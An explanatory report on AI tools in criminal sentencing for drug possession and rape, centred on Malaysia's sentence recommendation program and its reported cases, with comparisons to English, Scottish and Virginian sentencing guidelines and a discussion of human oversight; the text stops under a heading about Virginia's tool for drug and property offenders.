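# AI in sentencing for sexual and drug offences, and the case for human oversight bodies

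## What does a judge decide at sentencing, and where does AI come in?

At sentencing, a court decides the punishment of a person who has pleaded guilty or been found guilty at trial. Judges have long used statutes, earlier decisions, probation officers' reports and, in some countries, written guidelines to help them decide. More recently, courts have also used software. Some programs propose a sentence based on the facts of a case, while others score how likely the offender is to commit another crime. Drug and sexual offences were among the first for which courts used such programs. In February 2020, courts in Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, began using a program that recommends sentences. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that the program was intended to achieve parity in sentencing and covered two offences, drug possession and rape. The United Nations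 Development Programme's *The Algorithm in the Courtroom* (2026) found that AI is changing justice systems across Asia and the Pacific faster than the frameworks for governing it are developing.

### From conviction to sentence

The legislature sets the limits of a sentence. Under section 12 of Malaysia's *Dangerous Drugs Act 1952*, a person convicted of possessing a listed drug faces a fine of up to 100,000 ringgit, up to five years in prison, or both. The section sets no minimum, so a small fine and a five-year term are both lawful. In England and Wales, the maximum sentence for rape is life imprisonment. Such wide limits leave most of the decision to the judge.

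The judge must also consider what the punishment is for, and the law usually gives several purposes. Section 57 of the UK Parliament's *Sentencing Act 2020* requires courts to have regard to the punishment of offenders, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, the protection of the public, and reparation to the people affected by the offence. The Australian state of Victoria has a slightly different list, set out in the Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Purposes*, which includes denunciation, or publicly condemning the conduct, and separates deterring the offender from deterring others. Punishment in the sense of desert is based on what the offender did, while deterrence, protection and rehabilitation concern what may happen next. These aims can conflict. A man with a heroin addiction who comes before the court for the tenth time with a small amount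 may deserve little punishment for the act itself, be very likely to repeat it, and do better in treatment than in prison. Neither statute ranks its purposes, so the judge must decide how to rank them.

Guidelines narrow the judge's choice of sentence. In England and Wales, they are written by the Sentencing Council, a public body. The court first places the offence in a category based on the harm done and the offender's culpability (roughly, how much he was to blame), then adjusts the sentence from a starting point. The Council's *Rape* guideline has six possible starting points, each with a range around it.

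| | Culpability A (such as significant planning, abuse of trust, or recording the offence) | Culpability B (no such factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm 1 (extreme) | 15 years (13–19) | 12 years (10–15) |
| Harm 2 (such as severe psychological harm, abduction, or added violence) | 10 years (9–13) | 8 years (7–9) |
| Harm 3 (no listed factor) | 7 years (6–9) | 5 years (4–7) |

The judge adjusts the sentence for aggravating and mitigating factors, which are facts that justify a heavier or lighter sentence within what the law allows. In a worked example for another offence, the Sentencing Academy's *Sentencing guidelines* starts at four years in a range of three to six. The court raises the sentence for previous convictions, lowers it for good character and genuine remorse, and then reduces it further if the defendant pleaded guilty. The judge still decides how many months to take off for remorse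 and how much weight to give an old conviction, which the English guidance treats as less relevant the longer ago it was.

Guidelines also differ in how strictly courts must follow them. An English court must follow the relevant guideline unless it is satisfied that doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. A Scottish court must have regard to the relevant guideline and give reasons if it decides not to follow it, according to the Scottish Sentencing Council's *Rape Sentencing guideline*, in force since 1 September 2026. A sentence above or below the recommended one is called a departure, whether the recommendation comes from a guideline or from software.

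A judge's reasons matter because a higher court may have to review them. The defendant can appeal against a sentence as too severe. In England and Wales, the government's law officers can also refer a sentence to the Court of Appeal as unduly lenient. CaseMine's *R v Blachford [2025] EWCA Crim 1542* discusses a 2025 rape case in which the Solicitor General did this. A 2026 law gives victims more time to challenge lenient sentences, according to the UK government's *Victims come first in new justice law*.

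### What courts mean by disparity

Disparity between judges exists when two courts pass different sentences in cases that are alike in every way the law treats as relevant. Different sentences alone do not prove disparity, since the facts may have differed too.

When David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, demonstrated the Malaysian program, he said he hoped for consistent sentences and "not one magistrate giving a fine and another giving two years' imprisonment", Disruptive Tech Asia reported. Section 12 allows both of those sentences, so the statute alone cannot prevent the inconsistency. Wong also expected the program to save time because magistrates would no longer have to look up previous cases while listening to the lawyers, according to a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

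Disparity between groups of defendants is different from disparity between judges. If every judge in a country were equally harsh towards one group, the judges would be consistent with each other but the group would still be worse off. *AI be the judge* (Freiberger, 2024) cites the Lammy review, a 2017 inquiry into the treatment of ethnic minorities by the justice system of England and Wales, which put the odds of prison for a drug offence around 240% higher for minority offenders than for white ones. Later studies that compared crimes of similar severity still found ethnic disparities. Part of the gap may arise because minority defendants plead guilty less often, and so less often receive the reduction for doing so. Elizabeth Tiarks, a criminal lawyer whom Freiberger interviewed, thinks the size of the problem is very uncertain.

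### Four kinds of tool

People use "AI in sentencing" to describe programs that have little in common. The simplest way to separate them is by what the user enters and what the program produces.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the judge must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of past sentences | Search terms, such as the offence and the weight of the drug | Earlier cases and their sentences | Which cases are really alike, and what follows from them |
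| Sentence recommendation system | Coded facts about the offence and the offender | A sentence or a range | Whether this case fits the pattern |
| Risk assessment tool | Criminal record, age, employment, housing and the like | A score or band for reoffending | How much the risk should count, and the sentence itself |
| General language model | Whatever the judge types | Text, possibly with a figure in it | Whether any of it is right |

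A database of past sentences is an electronic version of what Wong's magistrates did by hand. It retrieves cases, and the judge compares them.

A sentence recommendation system also compares the case with earlier ones. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) lists what a court enters in the version used in Peninsular Malaysia: the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and prior record, plus the quantity of drugs in a drug case. The program returns a range based on the sentences in comparable earlier cases. Freiberger explains the principle for systems that use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. If every armed robbery in the training data had led to a ten-year sentence, the program would propose ten years for the next one. Such a recommendation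 is therefore an estimate of what courts have usually done, and the data cannot show whether they were right to do it.

A program trained on past sentences also reflects the law in force when courts passed them. The UK Parliament's *Sentencing Act 2026* created a presumption that judges will suspend prison sentences of 12 months or less, so the offender stays out of prison unless he breaches the terms. The change applies to convictions from 22 March 2026, according to a Sentencing Council notice. A program trained on earlier English sentences would keep recommending immediate prison terms in cases where Parliament now wants most of them suspended, until someone retrained or corrected it.

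*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment tools, describes them as predicting an outcome *Y*, such as a new arrest, a new conviction or a failure to appear in court. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), which depends only on recorded characteristics *X*, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is what the judge can see and the tool cannot, such as remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner, which may sway the judge without carrying much information. According to the review, most tools in use are older statistical checklists, and few involve machine learning. A judge who accepts that a man has a 60% chance of reoffending still has to decide whether that calls for a longer term, closer supervision or treatment, and how far it may outweigh what he deserves for the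 present offence.

Risk scores usually reach the judge inside another document. In the UK, according to Ugwudike's *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, probation officers include them in pre-sentence reports, along with a proposed sentence. She cites official figures showing that in 2022 courts imposed immediate custody in 89% of the cases where a report proposed it. This agreement does not measure the score's influence, because the officer and the judge were looking at the same offence and the same record. Her main caution is that a score indicates that some people with a given profile reoffend, but cannot show whether this defendant will.

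Unlike all of these, general language models such as ChatGPT have no fixed input form and no defined output. A judge can ask one to summarise a file, find a precedent or suggest a sentence, and will get fluent text in each case. Sabra's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* reports a UNESCO survey in which 41% of judges had used such models for work. The most common use of AI tools generally was searching for information (43%), followed by drafting (28%). Only 6% said they used the output without checking it, and 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. The figures do not show how many of these judges were passing criminal sentences.

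### From decision support to automated sentencing

Any of the four tools can play a small or large part in the decision. Sabra sorts court software in Asia, Africa and Latin America into clerical, recommendation and what he calls semi-decision-making systems. Slightly finer categories are useful for sentencing, based on how much the judge still does.

In its smallest role, the software transcribes hearings or sorts documents, and affects the punishment only through its errors. In a larger role, it supplies information, such as past cases or a risk score. In a still larger role, it proposes a sentence, which the judge may adopt, change or ignore. Malaysia places its system at this third level, and has described it to the United Nations as a "non-binding guideline for judges". All of these uses are decision support, meaning that the software advises and a judge passes sentence.

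A legislature could go further and make the recommendation the default, so that it stood unless the judge gave reasons against it. English law already treats its written guidelines in roughly this way, though using software in that role would be new. The last step is automated sentencing, in which the output becomes the sentence without a judge's own decision. Sabra found no fully autonomous system that issues final court decisions in the countries he studied, but he did find systems whose influence is hard to classify. In Brazil, a program called Victor identifies which appeals meet the test for review by the Supreme Court, a screening that people used to do. He thinks it arguable that the program now decides whether an appeal meets that test.

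Laws and policies often require a "human in the loop" as a safeguard, meaning that a person must review each AI output before it takes effect. A judge can meet this requirement by working out the sentence independently before looking at the AI's recommendation, but also by reading the recommendation first and approving it in a few seconds.

### Why drug possession and rape are different tests

Drug possession suits this kind of software in two respects. Courts deal with it often, so there are many past sentences to compare, and the central facts are the substance and its weight, which a laboratory can report. In Malaysia, weight can change the legal sentencing range. The law firm Low & Partners reproduces the provisions in *Section 39A (1) Dangerous Drugs Act 1952* and *Section 39A (2) Dangerous Drugs Act 1952*. For one group of synthetic drugs, a total of 5 to 30 grammes brings two to five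 years in prison and three to nine strokes of whipping. A total of 30 grammes or more brings five years to life and at least ten strokes. For heroin, five grammes is enough for the higher range.

In England, the possession guideline sets the offence category by the class of drug and doesn't consider weight at that step. The Sentencing Council's draft of the guideline, *Possession of a controlled drug* (2019), gives a range from a fine to 51 weeks in prison for a Class A drug such as heroin. Class is as easy to enter in a form as weight, but neither determines whether to punish or treat a person with an addiction, and two judges given the same class and weight can reasonably disagree about that.

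Rape is harder to reduce to entries in a form. The English guideline assumes a basic level of psychological harm in every case, and the Sentencing Council explained in its *Sexual Offences Guideline Consultation* that the violation is harm in itself. The judge assesses any harm beyond that level. Expert evidence may help but is not necessary, and the judge may rely on the victim's statement or on how the victim appeared while giving evidence. Deciding whether there was an abuse of trust needs "a close examination of the facts". A teacher or a carer may be in a position of trust, and so may a late-night taxi driver with a lone passenger. The Scottish guideline adds grooming, deception, and threats or coercion to the factors that raise culpability, and also leaves the court to decide whether a position of trust existed.

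These assessments can double the starting point for a sentence. In an English case with none of the listed factors, the starting point is five years. It rises to eight if the judge finds severe psychological harm, and to ten if the judge also finds an abuse of trust. Both findings depend on reading people and relationships, and both come before any adjustment to the starting point. The Blachford appeal similarly depended on how to grade very serious psychological harm that was arguably short of the most extreme, and on what to make of a casual sexual relationship between the two people.

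A sentence recommendation system can include a box for severe harm or for abuse of trust. But someone has to decide whether to tick it, and that person makes much of the sentencing decision outside the software. If the form has no such box, the system treats cases the same way even when a judge would distinguish between them. Consistent recommendations would mean less for rape than for possession, because in rape cases they would depend on different judges filling in the form the same way.

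### Two meanings of human oversight

When officials promise that humans will oversee a sentencing program, they usually mean the judge in the individual case. That judge knows the defendant's circumstances, has heard both sides, and can depart from the program's recommendation. An appeal court gives a second set of judges the same kind of control, but they also deal with one sentence at a time.

The other meaning is oversight of the program as a whole by an oversight body, a standing group of people with authority to approve, audit and suspend the program and to hear complaints about it. This body would not sentence anyone. It would review the records of all cases, including what courts entered, what the program recommended and what judges then did. Suppose a program adds two months whenever the offender is unemployed. The judge in any one case sees a recommendation of 14 months and cannot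 tell that it would have been 12 if the offender had a job. Someone who compares a thousand recommendations can find this out. But a judge may learn in court that a defendant was coerced into carrying the drugs, which someone reviewing the records would miss if nobody had entered it.

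## How does Malaysia's system work, and what have judges done with it?

Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak state government, built Malaysia's sentence recommendation system for the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, which began using it in February 2020. Courts in Peninsular Malaysia started a trial of a similar program in July 2021. Published accounts call the system AICOS or the AI Sentencing System. Details are public for four cases in which a magistrate used the system. Magistrates followed the recommendation in two and imposed a heavier punishment in the other two.

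### Why the courts wanted it

Richard Malanjum, a former head of the Sabah and Sarawak courts, raised the idea of using AI in sentencing at the 2019 ceremony opening the legal year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Courts go high-tech with AI to ensure consistency in sentencing* (2020). A year later David Wong, by then Chief Judge, announced that the program was ready. Davidson's *Sarawak and Sabah courts to use AI to guide sentencing* (2020) calls Wong the brain behind the project.

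Wong wanted consistent sentences and shorter hearings. His successor, Abang Iskandar bin Abang Hashim, gave the same two reasons when Liew interviewed him in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*. He said lawyers could raise as many factors as they liked and hand in earlier decisions, which took the court at least an hour to read. The program takes a few minutes. He said it had saved the courts time, though the interview gives no figure.

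A non-binding recommendation can still bring sentences closer together. The legal scholar Vincent Chiao makes this argument in work that *Seeing Eye to AI* (Mohd Nizam, 2021) applies to New Zealand. Judges differ partly because they do not know what their colleagues have done in similar cases. Suppose two magistrates would give 6 and 18 months on the same facts, and a program shows both of them that the typical sentence is 12. If each moves halfway towards it, they give 9 and 15, and the gap falls from 12 months to 6. This makes sentences more consistent but leaves the typical sentence unchanged, so if courts were too harsh before, they would still be too harsh.

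To find out whether this happened in Sabah, a researcher would have to compare the spread of sentences in similar cases before and after February 2020. Abang Iskandar cited no such comparison.

### From past sentences to a recommendation

The courts began moving to electronic filing and case management in 2009, and the developers drew on the case details stored in those systems, according to *Malaysia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system by the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Mohd Nizam, then a law student in New Zealand, interviewed members of the Sabah and Sarawak courts' AI committee by video in August 2021. They told her that the work took about six months, including data collection, software development and consultation with court users.

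The pilot covered possession of drugs under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code. Abang Iskandar said the courts chose these offences because they had the most data on them. Possession carries up to five years in prison, while rape carries up to 20 years and possible whipping, with heavier penalties if any of the aggravating circumstances in section 376 is present.

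The program bases its recommendations on sentences from 2014 to 2019 in the courts' database, according to *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance* (Chee, 2020). The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, examined the tool in a 2020 report by Claire Lim and Rachel Gong. The institute called five years of data "somewhat limited" compared with the databases used elsewhere, according to *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022).

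The number of cases matters more than the number of years. A form with five age bands, four types of occupation, three marital statuses, two answers on previous convictions and five bands of drug weight would have 600 possible combinations. Even 3,000 past cases would average only five per combination, and many combinations would have none. The program must then estimate from cases that match on some facts and differ on others. How well it does this depends on its method, which the public knows little about.

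The committee told Mohd Nizam that the system uses data analytics and machine learning, and that details of the model were confidential. It said the judiciary planned to own the model in future so that defendants could see how it worked. Mohd Nizam counts a sentencing program as accurate if its predictions resemble human judges' sentences. Developers can measure this by withholding some past cases from training and checking how closely the program predicts their sentences. Her account of the interview includes no such figure. Without one, a magistrate who sees a recommendation of ten months cannot tell whether the program usually comes within two weeks of the sentence a court would have given or misses it by half a year.

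Sarawak Information Systems said it had removed race from the algorithm to address concerns about bias. Without that input, the program cannot weigh a defendant's race directly, although other inputs may act as proxies for it. The Khazanah report called such measures valuable but said "they do not make the system perfect".

### The first hearing, step by step

The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the first case, heard in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, by the magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun. An unemployed 26-year-old man pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grammes of syabu, a local name for methamphetamine. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good behaviour bond, which would have kept his client out of prison, citing the small amount of the drug and crowded prisons. The prosecution wanted a prison sentence as a deterrent, because the offence was rampant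 in Sabah.

The magistrate then opened the program and displayed it on a large screen in the courtroom. She typed in the weight of the drug, the man's age, occupation and marital status, and whether he had a previous conviction. The program recommended nine months in prison, with what she called "a higher estimated probability of 52.56%". She asked the man whether he still pleaded guilty, and he did. She invited both sides to comment on the recommendation, and both kept to their earlier submissions. She then imposed nine months, counted from the date of his arrest.

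This sequence gave the defence some protection. The magistrate had heard both sides before she saw a number, and both sides could respond to it before she passed sentence. The courts had planned to go further, according to OpenGov Asia, by letting accused persons know the likely outcome before deciding how to plead. In this case the man learned it after pleading guilty, but had a chance to change his mind.

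The 52.56% may be the program's estimate of the chance that a court would give nine months on these facts. It may instead come from comparing prison with other punishments and finding prison slightly more likely, which would fit the magistrate's word "higher". It is not the chance that nine months was the right sentence, since the program has no information about what is right. On either reading, the program put almost half of the probability on other outcomes. That gave the defence a good argument for a bond if most of the remainder was on fines and bonds, but helped the prosecution if most was on longer terms. The Sun's account gives no figures for the alternatives.

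### Conflicting lists of inputs

Published accounts differ on which facts the program uses. The table compares what the magistrate in Kota Kinabalu entered, the list in Liew's interview with Abang Iskandar, and the Blavatnik School of Government's list for the Peninsular Malaysia version.

| Input | The Sun (Sabah, 2020) | Liew (Sabah and Sarawak) | Blavatnik School of Government (Peninsula) |
|---|---|---|---|
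| Age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occupation or employment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nationality | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Criminal history | Previous convictions | "Past acquittals" | Prior criminal record |
| Weight of drug | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

Some of the differences may be harmless. The Sun gave its list as examples, so the magistrate may also have entered nationality and gender. The form may also vary by offence. The committee told Mohd Nizam that for drug possession it had first identified the factors that lawyers raised most often, and a form for rape would need different ones.

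"Past acquittals" is a more serious matter, because if the program really used them to recommend heavier sentences, it would punish people for charges that courts had rejected. Liew explains the term as a finding that a person is not guilty of a crime. *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022) also lists past acquittals, but this is weak confirmation because its list has the same six items in the same order as Liew's, and both are described as having five.

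Two lists include acquittals, most likely because someone wrote "acquittals" for "convictions". Both lists omit previous convictions, which are an ordinary sentencing factor. The magistrate entered previous convictions in open court, and the Blavatnik School of Government lists the prior criminal record. A copy of the input form would show which word is correct.

Liew also writes that the program reads the past case files that lawyers submit, but at the first hearing the magistrate filled in a short form instead, and the relevant earlier cases were already in the program's data. A lawyer can still show the magistrate a helpful precedent, but nothing in The Sun's account suggests that it would change the program's recommendation.

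None of the three lists includes a guilty plea, remorse, addiction or the reason the person had the drug. The committee said judges could depart from the recommendation when a case involved factors missing from the system, and that it hoped to add more over time.

### Rape and the yes/no question

For rape, one input is whether the victim "suffered psychological distress". Sanghvi and colleagues point out that the program accepts only yes or no, although distress varies in degree.

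Suppose the average sentence was 12 years in past cases marked "yes" and 10 years in otherwise similar cases marked "no". The program can learn that a "yes" goes with about two more years, but not how much longer sentences were when the victim could not leave her home for a year than when she slept badly for a month, because both cases have the same entry. A judge who thinks the difference should count must add or subtract time without the program's help.

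The question may also separate very few cases, because some distress is to be expected after almost any rape, as the English guideline recognises. If nearly every case has a "yes", the entry gives the program almost no information. The few marked "no" may be ones where the court file did not record the victim's state of mind. A scale from one to five would capture more, but judges would have to agree on what a three meant, and the developers would have fewer past cases at each level to learn from.

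It is uncertain whether a court has used the program in a rape case. In February 2020, The Star reported that it was in use for both rape and drug possession. In August 2021, the committee told Mohd Nizam that the program was available only for drug possession. Abang Iskandar told Liew that courts used it for drug possession in Sabah and for rape and sexual assault in Sarawak. Chandran writes that the cases in the Khazanah analysis all involved rape or drug possession, but that would be true even if they were all drug cases. The Blavatnik School of Government describes three court decisions involving the system, none of which concerns rape. No reported case therefore supports the claim that the program makes rape sentences more consistent.

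### Four cases

The reported cases are three convictions for possessing methamphetamine and one for a minor assault.

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Magistrate's sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Possession, 0.16 g | 9 months | 9 months | None clearly reported |
| Denis, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Possession, 0.01 g | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced the sentence |
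| Adrian Kheung, Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800–1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| Sukerdi, Sandakan, 2025 | Possession, 0.07 g | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld the sentence |

Denis Modili and the first defendant had the same lawyer and came before the same magistrate on the same day. SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Used Artificial Intelligence To Sentence 2 Drug Offenders* gives Modili's age as 43. The magistrate added two months to the recommendation to send "a clear message" to offenders and would-be offenders. Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history using artificial intelligence* reported that his new sentence ran alongside an eight-month sentence he was already serving for another drug case. Some of the new sentence therefore added nothing to his time in prison.

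The magistrate departed from the recommendation because she thought the usual sentence was too weak a deterrent, not because a fact was missing from the form, which was the reason the committee gave for departing. The past sentences in the data came from courts in the same region, where prosecutors may often have asked for deterrence, as the prosecutor did in the first case that day. If so, the ten months already included some extra time for deterrence, and the magistrate added more. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explanation, so its decision gives magistrates no guidance on when to depart from a recommendation or how much weight to give one.

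Harmindar Singh Dhaliwal, a former judge of the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, has used what appears to be this case to argue that human judgment must prevail. The Sun's *AI must remain assistive tool not decision maker says former judge* reports that he described a recommendation of ten months, with a probability of 54%, and a sentence of twelve months. The case shows that a magistrate can overrule the program, but it is a poor example of human judgment improving on a recommendation, because another judge then found the sentence too long.

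In Adrian Kheung's case, the magistrate set the fine 80% above the top of the recommended range. The Kuala Lumpur court received a range, while the Sabah court received a single figure with a probability.

Sukerdi bin Damit argued on appeal that the ten months the program recommended was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan, Sabah, dismissed the argument because the magistrate had "correctly applied the relevant principles of sentencing". In the passage that the Blavatnik School of Government quotes, the court assessed the magistrate's reasoning but did not consider whether the program's estimate was sound. An appeal court can uphold a sentence without deciding that question.

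The program recommended ten months for both Denis, who had 0.01 grammes, and Sukerdi, who had 0.07. It recommended nine months for the man in the first hearing, who had 0.16. These cases don't show that the program ignores weight, because other factors could explain the recommendations. Denis was already serving a sentence for another drug case, which may have raised his. Sukerdi's record, age and occupation could have pushed his up or down. All three amounts are tiny, so the program may treat them as the same. The developers may also have changed the program in the five years between Denis's case and Sukerdi's. Anyone with access to the program could measure the effect of weight in a few minutes by entering the same defendant twice and changing only the weight of the drugs.

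Sentences for this offence vary widely. In a more recent case, in February 2026, a magistrate in Kuching, the capital of Sarawak, sentenced a 53-year-old man to six months in jail for possessing 0.17 grammes of methamphetamine, according to the Sarawak Tribune's *Six months' jail for meth possession* (2026). The report does not mention AI. Without knowing the man's record, nobody can tell whether his sentence was inconsistent with the others or his case was less serious.

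### How often judges followed the recommendation

Judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the program's recommendation in a third of cases, according to the Khazanah analysis. In some of the other cases, they gave a lighter sentence because of mitigating factors, and in some they gave a heavier one because they thought the recommended sentence would not be a "strong enough deterrent". Chandran, who reports these findings, does not say how many cases the institute examined.

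The number of recommendations matters because a small sample would leave the rate very uncertain. If judges followed three recommendations out of nine, the usual 95% margin of error would put the underlying rate between about 7% and 70%. If they followed 100 out of 300, the range would be about 28% to 39%. The report came out in 2020, so it covers less than a year of use, when magistrates were still new to the program and senior judges and journalists were paying close attention. Magistrates may have become more or less willing to accept the program's recommendations since then.

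The meaning of the one-third figure also depends on what the institute counted as following the program. If only an exact match counted, so that giving nine months instead of ten was a departure, a third would be fairly high, since there are many possible sentences between a small fine and five years. If any sentence within a few months counted, a third would be low, and would suggest that the program was predicting sentences badly or that judges often disagreed with past practice.

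The courts' committee told Mohd Nizam that courts used the system in more than 90% of cases. This much higher figure measures something different, namely how often courts consulted the system before sentencing. The committee had not surveyed magistrates about their satisfaction with it, but it regularly asked them for feedback and reminded them to exercise their own judgment.

A low rate of agreement weakens a common fear, that magistrates would simply adopt whatever the program proposed, but it doesn't show that the recommendations had no effect. A magistrate who would have given six months may see a recommendation of ten and, through anchoring, settle on eight. That sentence would still be recorded as a departure from the recommendation.

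### The objections of lawyers

On the first day, Hamid Ismail told the court in Denis's case that using AI breached the Federal Constitution, and that the court should confine itself "to only materials presented in the court", according to the Malay Mail report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. He later told Chandran that the Criminal Procedure Code makes no provision for AI. Whether or not he is right in law, he had a good point about fairness. The magistrate let him respond to the recommendation, but he could not examine the past cases behind it. If a prosecutor had cited those cases, he could have read them and argued that they differed from his client's.

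He also thought the sentence recommended for his client was too harsh. Chandran writes that the judge followed the recommendation and that Hamid appealed. That does not fit Denis's case, where the magistrate imposed a harsher sentence than recommended. Hamid represented both men that day, so he may have been talking about the other one, or the article may have confused the two.

His broader objection was that AI cannot exercise discretion or weigh mitigating factors. Charles Hector Fernandez, a human rights lawyer, agreed, and added that sentences change with the times and with public opinion. The objection about discretion is weaker when the program only makes recommendations, because the magistrate can still weigh whatever it left out. Fernandez's point about change is harder to answer, because the program was trained on sentences from 2014 to 2019. Chandran could not reach Sarawak Information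 Systems to ask whether it had since expanded the data.

Hamid worried most that young magistrates might accept the program's answer without question. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he said. The Khazanah figure suggests that many did question it, at least at first. But the Blavatnik School of Government found that in July 2026 Malaysian courts still had no mandatory or systematic training in AI, so a new magistrate may not know what a probability of 54% means or when to distrust it.

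Lawyers also complained about consultation, which differed between the two parts of the country. Hamid said there had been no proper consultation in Sabah, while Sarawak Information Systems said it had held consultations and dealt with some of the concerns. Sanghvi and colleagues, citing the Khazanah report, describe regular meetings with lawyers and their associations, but they found no sign of proper consultation before the program reached Peninsular Malaysia. The Bar Council, which represents lawyers there, told Chandran that it was "not given guidelines at all" and had no opportunity to gather criminal lawyers' views. A lawyer in Kuala Lumpur could therefore face a recommendation in court without knowing which facts had produced it.

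### The extension to Peninsular Malaysia

On 22 July 2021, the office of the Chief Registrar of the Federal Court announced that lower courts in the Peninsula would start using AI sentencing guidelines. The Vibes' *Artificial intelligence in M'sian courts sends shivers* quotes its assurance that these were only a "quick guide and reference" for judges and magistrates. Sanghvi and colleagues set out the plan, which had three phases:

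- From July 2021, the guidelines would cover 20 offences: eight under the Penal Code, eight under the Road Transport Act and four under the Dangerous Drugs Act.
- From August 2021, they would cover another 30 offences under various laws.
- Between January and April 2022, they would extend to the offences recorded in the courts' electronic system.

This was a large step from two offences, and it is unclear how the developers obtained enough cases for 50, since the courts had chosen the original two because they had the most data on them. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the recommendations in the Peninsula were based on comparable cases decided in Sabah and Sarawak. This could make sentences more uniform across Malaysia, but it could also apply local policy in places where it does not belong. If magistrates in Sabah gave longer sentences because drug possession was rampant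 there, a program trained on those sentences would recommend similar ones in a Peninsular town where possession was not rampant.

In April 2022, Chandran reported that the federal authorities aimed to finish the trial that month. A spokesperson for the Chief Justice said only that the use of AI in courts was "still in the trial stage". Later accounts differ. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (June 2025) said the tools were "being gradually introduced" in the Peninsula. In December 2025, Chief Justice Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh said that courts in Sabah and Sarawak were already using AI for sentencing and that the judiciary was exploring its use in the Peninsula (Malay Mail, 2025). The Blavatnik School of Government, using information up to July 2026, describes the scope as nationwide.

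The Chief Justice is the best authority on what his own courts are doing, and they would not need to explore a program they already used routinely across the Peninsula. The word "nationwide" is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single entry that covers police facial recognition as well as sentencing tools. The same survey reports elsewhere that courts in "several states" have begun using AI for sentencing, and the only Peninsular case it describes is Adrian Kheung's, from 2021. Courts in the Peninsula most probably tried the program in 2021 and 2022 but did not make it a regular part of sentencing. Some may have kept using it, and the judiciary may now be considering a new version.

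The program is still used in Sabah and Sarawak. The Chief Justice said that magistrates and judges of the Sessions Court, which hears more serious cases, were "not bound by the suggestions made by the AI", and that AI lacks a human aspect. Neither he nor his predecessors have said how often judges now depart from its recommendations. The University of Sydney study may help show what judges think of them. Azrini Wahidin, Lemuria Carter and Haezreena Hamid plan to ask judges, magistrates and other court staff whether they trust the tools and whether the tools strengthen or weaken their discretion. The university announced the project in June 2025, and no findings appear to be public yet.

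## What do other tools used on drug and sexual offenders show?

The US state of Virginia has used risk assessment tools in sentencing since the late 1990s. One tool identifies low-risk drug and property offenders whom the court could keep out of prison, and another identifies high-risk sexual offenders and raises the top of their recommended sentencing range. Both are checklists that add up points, so they are simpler than Malaysia's program, which uses machine learning. But Virginia's sentencing commission collects worksheets from the courts and publishes the results every year, so there is much better evidence of what judges do with the recommendations.

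### Where Virginia's ranges come from

Both tools adjust recommendations in Virginia's sentencing guidelines. The state abolished parole for felonies (serious crimes) committed from 1995, and the legislature created the commission to write guidelines for the new system. The commission began with 105,624 felony cases from 1988 to 1992 and calculated how long people had actually spent in custody. Within each group of offenders with similar crimes and records, it left out the quarter who had served longest and the quarter who had served least. The middle term became the midpoint of the recommended range, and the shortest and longest remaining terms became its ends.

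The new rules kept punishment for drug offences roughly where it was. Someone who sold heroin or cocaine and had no earlier felony faced a recommended range of 7 to 16 months, with a midpoint of one year. Under parole, a five-year sentence for that crime had meant about ten months in custody, about the same as a one-year sentence under the new rules.

The drug guideline followed the courts' past practice, but for rape the legislature ordered sentences well above it. Rape offenders with no history of violence had served 5.6 years on average, and the legislature ordered an increase of 125%, which gave a midpoint of 12.6 years. For offenders with the most serious kind of violent record, the midpoint was 33.5 years.

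Virginia judges follow the sentencing guidelines more often in drug cases than in rape cases. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that, in the year to June 2025, judges followed them in 84% of 7,642 cases in the main drug category and in 72% of 191 rape cases. When judges departed from the guidelines for rape, they went below the recommendation almost twice as often as above it. They may do either because the guidelines are discretionary.

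These rates look high compared with the one-third that the Khazanah Research Institute reported for Sabah and Sarawak, but the figures are hard to compare. A Virginia judge can agree by choosing any sentence in a range that may be nine months wide, while the program in Sabah gave a single figure. High agreement is also weak evidence of influence, as with the proposals in UK pre-sentence reports.

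In Malaysia's first case, the magistrate filled in the form. In Virginia, a prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheets, and the judge must announce in court that he has reviewed them and later signs them. When prosecutors fill them in, one side controls the facts that produce the recommendation, unless the defence knows the worksheets well enough to find mistakes. The commission offers defence lawyers training for this reason, and its staff check the worksheets they receive for errors.

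### The tool for drug and property offenders

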